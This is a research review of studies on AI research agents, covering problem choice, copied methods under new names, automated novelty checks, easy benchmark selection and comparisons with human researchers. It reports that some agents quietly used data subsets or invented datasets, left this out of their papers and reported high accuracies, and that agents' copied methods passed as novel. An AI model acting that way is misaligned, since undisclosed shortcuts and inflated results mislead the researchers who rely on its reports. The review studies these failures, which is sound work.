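The best evidence that agents will choose hard problems comes from theoretical research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents choose their own problems within a scope that ranged from one topic to a whole field. They gave the agents literature and tools but no scientific ideas, asked for original and useful contributions, and told the agents that a publishable result was not a reason to stop.

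Within weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in optimization and the physical sciences. Gusev and Bernal Neira judge most of the advances to be "steps of the usual size", such as replacing a general mathematical bound with an exact one. But the agents also disproved a published conjecture in optimization and resolved three others. The disproof and two of the three other results have computer-checked proofs. These problems were hard, but other people had already posed them, so the agents showed ambition in choosing what to solve rather than in inventing new questions.

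The operators still influenced the results. They picked areas near their own work and used the agents' lists and recommendations to decide which topics to turn into full drafts. They have not finished reviewing the output, and their judgment of its typical size is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

### What selective reporting hides

Gusev and Bernal Neira released their agents' notes along with the drafts, so readers can see the ordinary results as well as the striking ones. Many demonstrations show less of what the agents produced. Fujimura points out, for example, that the developers of the template-free version of The AI Scientist submitted the outputs they considered most promising.

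If an agent picks an ambitious question in one run out of ten, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A developer who publishes only the most ambitious paper from those 20 runs will therefore usually publish one on an ambitious question, even though the agent picks modest questions 90% of the time.

If APE's operators displayed only the top-ranked papers, its agents might look more conventional than they are. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, compared 981 APE papers with about 1.7 million economics abstracts and found that AI papers ranked higher when they were in crowded areas of research. The 41 human papers showed no such pattern. The ranking came from an AI judge, which may rate familiar topics higher.

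Publishing the prompt also helps readers separate the agent's choices from the operator's. Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* does this, but for only five papers, which Claude wrote, often from a one-line topic. Fujimura's final evaluation also has only five, including a pilot that Fujimura decided to count after seeing three later results. An agent that chose an ambitious question 40% of the time would still choose none in five runs about 8% of the time. ResearchArena has more papers, but only three from each agent in each area. The APE collection has hundreds, but they all come from one project with one type of research.

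## How often is a new method an old one renamed?

Some of the new methods that Tang and Yang found in about 90% of AI ideas may be old methods under another name. An expert has to check each idea by searching for an earlier paper with the same method, which often takes more than an hour, so the best evidence comes from small samples.

### Thirteen experts look for the originals

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi collected 50 AI-written research documents. They generated 36 of them with an agent from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), which writes detailed project proposals. The other 14 were examples that the developers of that agent and of The AI Scientist had published to showcase their systems. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to presume that each document had copied its method and to look for the source. The experts scored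 what they found on a five-point scale.

| Score | Similarity to earlier work |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches that of one or two earlier papers, step for step |
| 4 | A large part of the method combines pieces of two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | The method clearly resembles some earlier papers but does not match any small set of them |
| 2 | The method slightly resembles earlier work |
| 1 | The method is completely new |

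Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed with the high scores, and lowered four scores by two points or more after hearing back. That left seven documents with a score of 5 and five with a score of 4, which together make up 24% of the 50. The share rises to 36% if it includes six more documents whose overlap the source papers' authors had not confirmed. The experts considered only two documents completely new.

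One of the copied proposals is a method for estimating how sure a language model is of an answer. It has the model answer the same question several times, measures how similar the answers are, and arranges the results in a "resonance graph". Lin and colleagues had published this approach in 2023, but they called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix, the usual mathematical name for a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. A search for "resonance graph" probably wouldn't find their paper. Gupta and Pruthi also traced DualDiff, a paper by The AI Scientist, to an earlier image-generation model called Switch Diffusion Transformer.

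If 24% of Tang and Yang's ideas also had borrowed methods, the share with a new method would fall from 90% to about 70%. This is only a rough guess, because the two studies used different agents, models and fields.

### Why earlier reviewers missed the copying

Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked researchers to review AI and human ideas, and the reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. But reviewers usually score a method as new if they don't recognise it, and they are less likely to recognise one described in unfamiliar terms. Nobody asked these reviewers to find a source, and they had no reason to suspect copying.

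In their reply to peer reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi compare their approach to looking for bugs in code, where people who assume bugs exist find more of them and others can then check whether the bugs are real. Early in the project, Gupta examined ten of the published examples in this way and found substantial overlap with earlier work in six.

Experts who presume copying may see it where there is none. Checking with the source authors is a partial safeguard, since their answers lowered some scores, but researchers may also be quick to recognise their own work in somebody else's. Only one expert scored each of the 36 new proposals, and the experts chose which three of five proposals to examine.

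The sample is also small and narrow. Even if the 50 documents were a random sample, 12 cases would be consistent with a true rate of about 14% to 37%. Forty documents came from one agent, and all came from models released in 2024 or earlier. The total also includes the six examples that Gupta flagged. If all six kept a score of 4 or 5 after the source authors replied, the other 40 documents contributed only six confirmed cases, or 15%.

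The most serious gap is that no human papers went through the same search, even though people also reinvent methods and borrow without credit. When a peer reviewer raised this point, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model look for complaints about copying in existing reviews of 990 human papers from four conferences. Depending on the conference, 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers had complaints that would merit a score of 4 or 5. However, nobody had told those reviewers to presume copying, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that such reviewers miss most copying. The AI rate is probably higher than the human rate, but this comparison can't show by how much.

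### What later studies found

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked a computer science professor to compare 30 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 30 human ideas, without revealing their sources. The professor preferred the human idea in every pair and judged none of Claude's ideas novel. The test was hard for Claude because the human ideas came from some of the highest-rated papers at ICLR 2026, while Claude had only the name of a research area to work from. The professor also applied the standard of a leading conference, so "not novel" could mean that an idea was trivial rather than copied.

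In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts compared AI-generated research questions with questions taken from human papers. The experts more often judged the human questions less obvious, with win rates of 78% and 56% in two comparisons. They said that many AI questions imitated the form of a research gap but were not very original.

Some AI ideas do anticipate later human research. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025. It found 407 ideas, about 14%, with a contribution that appeared in later human papers but not in earlier ones. A language model did the matching and compared each idea with only the eight nearest earlier papers, so it may have missed some older sources.

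*RINI* (2026) addresses a subtler kind of repetition, in which a system cites an earlier paper and claims to extend it with an idea the paper already contains. A citation therefore does not prove that the rest of a proposal is new.

### How a novelty check works, and where it fails

In the first version of The AI Scientist, the model checks the novelty of its own idea by writing a search query for Semantic Scholar, which returns up to ten papers with their titles, authors, abstracts and citation counts. The model compares the idea with these papers and either gives a verdict or writes another query, for up to ten rounds.

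Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested this procedure independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). They gave the system a simple film recommendation program and asked for ways to reduce the program's energy use. Running on GPT-4o, the system added ten ideas to the two examples the researchers had supplied, and its novelty check labelled all 12 novel.

Several of the methods were well known. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that trains a model through many small corrections. Micro-batching computes each correction from a small group of examples. Another was hybrid matrix factorization, an established type of recommendation method. The researchers' own two examples were also already in the literature.

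One of these examples, e-fold cross-validation, is a way to test a model with fewer repetitions. Papers on Semantic Scholar described it under that name, yet the check marked it as novel, and the finished manuscript did not cite those papers. So the check can fail even when a method has kept its name.

Beel and colleagues tested only one program, one dataset and one language model, and in earlier trials the novelty check had occasionally rejected an idea. Papoyan's *AI Scientist in Practice* repeated the test at the same university with five more ideas. The system labelled four of them novel, but Papoyan considered all five already known, judging informally and without a systematic literature search.

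Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that each deliberately copied one paper, then tested several detectors on them. Language models that searched Semantic Scholar caught between 51% and 68% of the copies. They caught about 89% when given the source paper, so most of the difficulty lay in finding it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a system for searching scientific literature, caught none. The filter in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's agent also uses a model to compare each idea with retrieved papers, and it removed only about 1% of ideas.

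### Searching by meaning and comparing by part

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Idea Novelty Checker to address this problem. The checker still searches by keyword, but it also searches for passages similar to the whole idea. An embedding model then picks the 100 papers closest in meaning to the idea, and a language model reranks them by whether they share its purpose, mechanism, evaluation or area of application. A final model judges the idea's novelty using the ten best matches and 15 examples labelled by experts.

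Shahid and colleagues tested the system on 58 ideas that were not novel. It caught 52 of them when it reranked by these parts, or facets, but only eight when it reranked by general relevance and three when it used keyword search alone. However, the test included no novel ideas, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Shahid and colleagues measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement equals what chance would produce and 1 when it is perfect.

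| Who judged the ideas | Agreement with an expert (kappa) |
|---|---|
| A second expert | 0.68 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 0.59 |
| The prompt from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's agent, with GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| The same prompt, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.19 |
| The prompt from The AI Scientist | 0.05 |

The Idea Novelty Checker leads Si, Yang and Hashimoto's prompt by only one idea, as the accuracy figures work out to 26 and 25 correct verdicts out of 32. It also had an advantage, because the people who labelled the test ideas had labelled the examples that guided it. The AI Scientist's prompt did badly partly because it reached no decision on 18 ideas, which then counted as "not novel". Every system received the same ten papers, so the comparison tests how well they judge novelty, not how well they search for papers.

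*Navigating Ideation Space* also provides evidence for comparing ideas part by part. Its method represents the components of an idea separately, and it matched expert novelty scores better than embeddings of the whole text did.

Liu and colleagues split each proposal into individual claims. Their system, ClaimNov, labels each claim as a problem, method, resource or result, and compares it with earlier claims of the same type. A final model then uses all the matches to determine whether to reject the proposal.

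Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov and seven existing checks using 95 papers too recent for the judging model to have seen in training. They rewrote each paper as four new proposals, each disguised differently. They placed the original among up to 19 related papers and counted how many of the 380 disguised proposals each check rejected. Then they removed the original, which should make the proposal look new. They also ran the checks on 400 of the AI ideas that matched later human papers. The table covers ClaimNov and five of the existing checks.

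| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected | Still rejected without the original | Ideas in later human papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 91 | 52% |
| The AI Scientist, template-free version | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto's agent | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

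The novelty check in the first version of The AI Scientist missed every known idea in Beel and colleagues' test but caught every disguised paper in Liu and colleagues' test. This is probably because the original was always among about 20 papers, so the check hardly had to search for it, and because Liu and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to give the verdict. The check also rejected half of the ideas that human researchers went on to publish. The filter from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's agent removed about 1% of ideas in its original setting but 96% of the promising ones in Liu and colleagues' test. A novelty check's record with one model and search method may therefore not carry over to another.

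ClaimNov and CoI-Agent were the only checks that caught most copies without rejecting many promising ideas. Their overall results did not differ significantly, but ClaimNov's final verdict cost about a quarter as much. These results may be optimistic, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguised the copies, wrote the AI ideas and judged both, and because using fixed lists of papers avoids the hardest part of the task.

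### The verdict depends on the wording

Language models are unreliable judges of novelty even when given the related work. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from conference papers whose reviewers had broadly agreed on how novel the work was. They gave seven models an idea and its related work and asked for a novelty score from 1 to 5, where 1 means that everything in the idea already existed. None of the models gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas whose correct score was 1.

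The models mostly answered 3 or 4. The best were off by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.86 for a program that always answered 3. Yet the models' written explanations often contained the same arguments as the reviewers'. The models could describe what an idea shared with earlier work but did not turn this into a suitable score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) finds the same tendency toward middling scores in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

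The models in Schopf and Färber's study almost never rated an idea as unoriginal, while several of the checks in Liu and colleagues' study flagged far too many ideas as unoriginal. The question format may explain part of this difference, because a five-point scale has a safe middle score that a pass-or-fail choice lacks.

Sternlicht and colleagues measured how much models' judgments of novelty depend on the wording of the question. They showed models pairs of ideas, and in each pair one idea came from a paper that reviewers had praised as original. In one version, they told GPT-5.4 that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. When they asked the question without mentioning reviewers, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 55.8% of the pairs that included an AI idea. Its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to less than 50%.

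More searching did not reliably improve judgements of novelty. In one case, a model first classified a combination of two concepts as new, as the reviewers had. After reading separate papers on each concept, it reclassified the idea as a mere combination of existing ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6, with only five retrieved abstracts per idea, scored 0.11 higher at a tenth of the cost.

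The Idea Novelty Checker and the check from the template-free AI Scientist did 8 to 29 points worse than a simple prompt to the same model. This may be partly because these two checks mainly test whether an idea already exists, while Sternlicht and colleagues counted an idea as novel only if it met the standard of a leading conference.

### Why removing copies leaves the small ideas

Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from all the retrieved papers, or if it offers a new combination of these or a new area of application. This is a reasonable test for copying, but the easiest way to pass it is to keep an existing question and change the method, which Tang and Yang found agents doing anyway. Many of the ideas in Beel and colleagues' test could also qualify as new applications, since they applied a known technique, such as pruning (removing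 the less useful parts of a model), to matrix factorization.

Liu and colleagues designed ClaimNov to let incremental work through. They point out that most science builds on earlier contributions, and count it as an advantage that ClaimNov "does not penalize the incremental follow-ups". When they inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov kept 91 of the proposals.

They also tested the checks on proposals based on conference submissions in which a reviewer had disputed one contribution. ClaimNov rejected 3% of the proposals based on accepted submissions and the same share of those based on rejected ones. The figures were 10% and 11% for CoI-Agent, and 53% and 40% for the first AI Scientist's check. Passing one of these checks therefore did little to predict whether human reviewers would think a paper good enough to publish.

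Filtering out copied ideas can leave the share of ambitious ones almost unchanged, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent proposes 100 ideas, of which 24 are copies, 70 are incremental and 6 are ambitious. A perfect novelty check removes the copies, which raises the ambitious share from 6% to about 8%. If the check also wrongly rejects half of the incremental ideas and half of the ambitious ones, the share stays at about 8%, but only three ambitious ideas remain.

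The result could be different if the agent replaces its rejected ideas with better ones. But the agent could also change one component, or only the vocabulary, and resubmit the idea. Liu and colleagues ran only a small pilot of this loop, which measured rejections and costs. They leave open how rejection affects the ideas an agent finally chooses.

Developers can ask a judge directly to look for small ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues' standard prompt warned against giving credit for trivial or incremental contributions. Without this warning, all six models became worse at picking the stronger idea in pairs that mixed human and AI ideas, while most did about as well as before on pairs of human ideas. They suggest that AI ideas may contain more of this trivial novelty, which a search for duplicates would not detect.

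## Do agents choose tests that are too easy?

An undemanding test can make a small idea look like a success. An agent might use a saturated benchmark, on which almost any competent method gets an impressive score. It might pick an easy or familiar benchmark when harder ones are available, but an easy benchmark leaves out the cases in which a method would fail. It might also build a small test set of its own, which can have both problems, and nobody else has a score on it for comparison.

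### Four more right answers in a thousand

Suppose an old method scores 98.0% on a benchmark with 1,000 test items and a new method scores 98.4%, which is four more right answers. If a method's true accuracy is exactly 98%, its score will vary across new sets of 1,000 items with a standard deviation of √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. The 0.4-point gain is smaller than one standard deviation.

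Researchers usually run both methods on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise but may still not show which method is better. For example, the new method might correct 12 of the old method's 20 errors and make eight new ones, for a total of 16. If the methods were equally good, each of the 20 items on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, and at least 12 would favour the new method about 25% of the time. Even if the new method corrected four errors and made no new ones, the chance of all four items favouring it by luck would be 1 in 16.

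Repeated attempts make a false gain more likely. If an agent tries ten variants that are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 98.4% or more is above 90%. Real variants share many errors, so the true chance is lower. But an agent that keeps only its best score will still often find a gain of 0.4 percentage points by luck.

A harder benchmark leaves room for gains large enough to detect with 1,000 items. A rise from 60% to 66% would be statistically significant even if each method were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 items. With separate samples, the rise from 98.0% to 98.4% would be significant only with about 8,500 items per method.

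### Twenty benchmarks with meaningless names

The most direct evidence on how agents choose benchmarks comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which used an invented task that no model could have seen in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

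Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, each with 1,000 test items. They named each dataset with a random five-letter code and shuffled the list for every run. Next to each code they put a supposed previous best score, which was higher for easier datasets. Two systems, Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist, each chose four of the 20 datasets 1,000 times with the scores shown and 1,000 times without them.

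Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the list. It took the first four benchmarks in 82.4% of the 945 runs with scores in which it chose any, and in 79.6% of 927 runs without scores. Random choice would pick exactly those four about once in 4,845 tries. Because the list was in random order, this did not favour easy datasets, but it would favour popular ones on a website that lists them first.

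Order also affected how Agent Laboratory measured success. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave it two equally valid ways to calculate accuracy, one weighted toward items with many shapes and the other toward items with many colours. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory used only that measure in all 20 runs, even when that measure gave the worse result. When the colour measure came first, it used both measures in 17 of 20 runs.

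The AI Scientist responded to the reported scores instead. It often named no benchmarks, although the prompt asked for them, so the results cover 308 ideas without scores and 350 with scores.

| Difficulty of the chosen benchmarks | With previous scores | Without previous scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
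| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Without scores, the system spread its choices fairly evenly, as one would expect when the names reveal nothing about difficulty. When it was given scores, nearly half its choices fell in the easiest group. The system had no other information about difficulty, so the scores must have driven the change.

It is less clear why the model tended to choose benchmarks with high scores. A high score leaves less room for improvement, which would be a reason to avoid a benchmark if the aim were to beat the previous best result. The model may have treated a high score as a sign of a reliable dataset, or it may have chosen benchmarks on which its own paper could report a high number. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also has no human comparison, and it used models from 2025 or earlier.

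Readers would have trouble telling from a finished paper that an agent had chosen too easy a test. Luo and colleagues used a language model to detect inappropriate benchmark selection in 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Its accuracy was 57.5%, barely better than guessing, when it was given only the paper, and 72.5% when it was also given the code and logs.

### Tests the agents made themselves

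Another experiment by Luo and colleagues revealed a habit they were not studying. They made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong to catch systems that trained on test data. A method that had learned the true rule would score about 80% or 70%, respectively, and a much higher score would be suspicious. They ran each system 20 times.

Neither system trained on the test data. (Kasirzadeh says they did in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, but the paper reports no such case.) However, in five runs The AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Three of those runs reported an accuracy of 100% and a fourth reported 97.5%.

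Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper. In one run, it used a subset of the data and scored 71%, just above the 70% limit. If the subset had 1,000 items, luck alone would produce a score that high about a quarter of the time. In the other, it invented a dataset and scored only 66%. In the logs, the agent gave faster training or prototyping as its reason, which suggests that it was trying to save time rather than inflate its result.

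The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also used home-made tests to reject their own hypotheses, relying on small, hand-curated or synthetic datasets. Self-built tests were also common in the trial with 936 agents. Maier reports that in most of their studies of continual learning (how models learn new tasks without losing old skills), the agents diagnosed a problem in a testbed they had built.

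### What agents choose outside the laboratory

No study has measured what share of the benchmarks chosen by AI agents is saturated. To find out, researchers would have to record the best published score on each benchmark when the agent chose it and compare that with the highest achievable score, which is below 100% if some labels are wrong. They can't get this figure from the experiment with 20 invented datasets, because its previous scores were invented too.

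The 2026 evidence on dataset choice concerns a different question. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the task, related work and method from each of 300 leading machine learning conference papers and had them plan the experiments. GPT-5.2 then compared each plan with the paper's actual experiments and scored six parts of the plan from 0 to 5.

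Choosing datasets was one of the weakest parts, with average scores ranging from 1.63 to 2.39 across models, with and without web search. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the highest total score without web search, scored 4.62 for planning further analyses but only 2.01 for datasets. Web search did not significantly change the total score for five of the seven models.

The judge used the original paper's choice of dataset as its reference, so a model could lose points for a suitable dataset that the paper had not used. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model chose an easy dataset. It may have chosen one that was too hard, irrelevant or merely different.

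Convenient data don't necessarily produce favorable results. Fujimura's five final papers all used public data, but none reported a clear success for the method it tested. Fujimura had told the agent to submit negative results as they were, so the agent had one less reason to look for an easy success.

### Convenience, fame and rewards for winning

Agents may choose easy tests because they are convenient. An agent can download a public dataset with a line or two of code, and a small one lets it finish an experiment before time runs out. According to the data statement in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the template-free AI Scientist used datasets available through the Hugging Face Hub, a website that hosts datasets and models, except for a set of crop disease images and two well-known image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. But the Hub hosts hard datasets as well as easy ones,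 and it is unclear from the statement whether the agent chose the Hub itself or was instructed to use it.

There is some direct evidence that long run times lead agents to use smaller tests. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine learning papers with minimal human help. When a task was long or complicated, the coding agent sometimes switched to a "sample" or "test" mode, which caused failures later. Agent Laboratory's stated reason for inventing a dataset was also speed.

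A model may also favour datasets that appear often in its training data. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents kept returning to popular tools and conventions even when told to use something else. In their example involving a dataset, they told the agent to use HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI safety, and to handle its data fields properly. The agent used HarmBench but assumed that it had the usual "Prompt" and "Response" columns. This shows the agent assuming a familiar format despite an instruction, but it doesn't show the agent choosing a well-known dataset over a better one. The evidence also comes from only four projects, and Trehan and Chopra did not count how often the problem occurred.

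The third possible cause is a system that rewards winning. Both systems in Luo and colleagues' study use a language model to decide which experiment to develop or report. To test what it valued, the researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. (Validation data is a separate set for comparing versions before the final test.)

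The share of choices going to the experiment with the worst training and validation results rose from 0% to 49% in The AI Scientist and from 1% to 10% in Agent Laboratory. Researchers normally keep test scores out of these decisions because choosing the highest one turns lucky results into reported gains, as with the ten variants above. A system that selects this way would also tend to keep a run that had switched to an easier test. Luo and colleagues suspect that this internal feedback encouraged the undisclosed use of small and synthetic datasets, but they did not change the feedback to test this. They also did not test whether the automated reviewers that grade finished papers reward wins on easy benchmarks.

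Maier writes that in the trial with 936 agents, where negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The trial had no comparison group that earned credit only for positive results, so the effect of equal credit is uncertain.

In the experiment with 20 benchmarks, showing The AI Scientist the previous scores was enough to change which datasets it chose. Convenience and fame can't explain its preference for easy datasets, because all the datasets were equally large and simple to load, and none had a recognisable name. In ordinary research, all three causes could push an agent toward the same dataset, since a famous benchmark is often easy to download and has high published scores.

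### Human researchers also reuse a few datasets

Human researchers relied on a small number of datasets well before AI agents began doing research. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined machine learning papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that researchers working on the same task increasingly used the same few datasets, many of which had been created for other tasks.

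In AIhub's 2022 interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch said that the study covered about 130 research communities and that datasets from about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all use. Koch said this was because good datasets are expensive to make and because researchers may need to use a widely recognised dataset for others to take their paper seriously, even if they know of a more suitable one. Koch stressed that the study did not measure whether this concentration had distorted scientific progress.

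Shared datasets let researchers compare their methods directly. An agent that picks a standard benchmark for this reason is doing what a careful human would do. Agent Laboratory had no such reason to choose the first four codes on a shuffled list. But nobody has given human researchers the same list, so we don't know whether they would also prefer the datasets with high scores.

Later surveys suggest that reuse remains common, though not in every field. *AgentExpt* (2025) covers 108,825 AI papers and reports strong reuse of datasets. It also reports that reuse of baselines, the existing methods researchers compare their own against, has stayed above 70% in recent years. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that 517 papers on recommendation software use 270 datasets in total, but a few benchmarks dominate. *LAND* (2026) reports that the median paper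 in neuromorphic computing, which takes its designs from the brain, cites only one dataset.

Research on AI models for satellite and other geographic data has almost the opposite problem, with many benchmarks used by only one paper. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counts 401 benchmarks in 152 papers and finds that concentration on the popular ones has not increased since 2023. The number of benchmarks used by only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Results on those benchmarks are as hard to compare with other work as results on a test an agent built for itself.

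## Are agents more incremental than human researchers?

Agents look much more incremental than humans when compared with papers from leading conferences. The difference is small when they are compared with ordinary preprints, and in one study of quick proposals, experts rated the AI ideas as more novel. The trial with 936 agents in 35 laboratories includes two such comparisons, which show how much the result depends on the choice of human work.

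### One trial, two sets of human papers

Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues reported the trial in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint whose results Maier summarises. The human operators had to leave even debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

Continual learning was the agents' largest line of research. Ahmad and colleagues compared the 125 core studies on it with 166 human papers on the subject, all accepted at leading machine learning and language conferences in 2025 and 2026.

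| Share of papers that | Agent studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Where agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned their answer into a method or benchmark for the field. The agents also rarely built long lines of work on each other's results. Across the trial, their citation chains were no deeper than expected by chance.

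The conferences had selected the human papers partly for novelty, while nobody had selected the agent studies this way. Suppose the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions. Of every 1,000 submissions, they would accept 250, about 225 of which would introduce something new. If reviewers accepted every submission that introduced something new, those 225 would make up 22.5% of all submissions, close to the agents' 20%. If reviewers accepted half of such submissions, the share would be 45%, and if they accepted a third, 67.5%. Reviewers surely reject many papers with new methods, so selection probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

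The two groups also had different incentives. The trial gave negative results equal credit, so an agent could diagnose a problem and stop there. Human researchers who want a paper accepted at a leading conference have more reason to add a fix that beats existing methods. This difference matters most for the second row of the table.

In the other comparison, Ahmad and colleagues matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. The preprints did not have to pass peer review, so they are closer to ordinary human work. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale without seeing who wrote them.

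| Quality | Agent score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education reported that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts" than humans. That description fits the continual learning papers much better than it fits this table.

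The novelty gap of 0.39 points could understate or overstate the real difference. AI judges tend to give middling scores for novelty, which would shrink the gap. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that AI reviewers pay less attention to novelty and more to technical validity than experts do. In another part of the trial, all 21 configurations of AI judges that read only text failed a simple check involving scrambled words, and the two Gemini judges also read only text.

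However, the first laboratory used a structured process to replicate earlier studies. Replications are unoriginal by design, so they may have lowered the agents' average for novelty. This laboratory also accounted for all of the agents' overall advantage. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

The two comparisons differ in subject and method as well as in the human papers they use, so the selection of human papers can't explain all of the difference between their results. The first records only whether a paper introduced anything new, so a small new method counts the same as a major new theory, while the second rates how novel the paper seems.

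### Ideas that experts rated as more novel

The best-known result in favour of AI comes from an older study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas (24 did both). All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, within seven topics such as coding, factuality and social bias.

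The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search for related papers and write 4,000 short ideas for each topic. A program then removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200. The model ranked these in a tournament, and the best ones went to the reviewers. A language model also rewrote the human and AI ideas in the same style so that reviewers could not easily tell them apart.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This gap is about twice as large as the one in the blinded part of the 936-agent trial and runs in the opposite direction. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was statistically significant.

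In their written comments, reviewers also described some human ideas as incremental. The human ideas stayed closer to existing research and often addressed common problems or used common datasets. One reviewer complained that an idea added only one step to a known method. Another wrote of a human idea, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

Si and colleagues, however, were comparing fairly typical human ideas with the agent's top picks from about 200. The 49 human writers ranked their submissions, on average, at about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. Thirty-seven of them thought of their idea during the study. The writers had ten days for the task and spent an average of 5.5 hours on it.

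The study also did not test whether agents are more cautious than humans in choosing a research area. Si and colleagues matched the topics of the human and AI ideas, which made the ratings fairer, because models might otherwise propose projects on safer topics that reviewers might find less exciting.

A high novelty score is also not strong evidence of an original idea. Gupta and Pruthi later found copied methods in some proposals from the same agent. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to predict which ideas the other half would rank near the top or bottom, the predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

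### What happened when people tried the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea within that researcher's preferred topics, using 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas in total. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the central method. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

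| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 ideas, none of those differences was statistically significant. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not on novelty. That analysis overstates the evidence because it treats reviews of the same paper as independent.

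The results therefore no longer show an AI advantage in novelty, but they don't establish a human advantage either. Even with every review counted separately, the 95% confidence interval for the final difference runs from about 0.3 points in the AI's favour to 0.7 points in the humans' favour.

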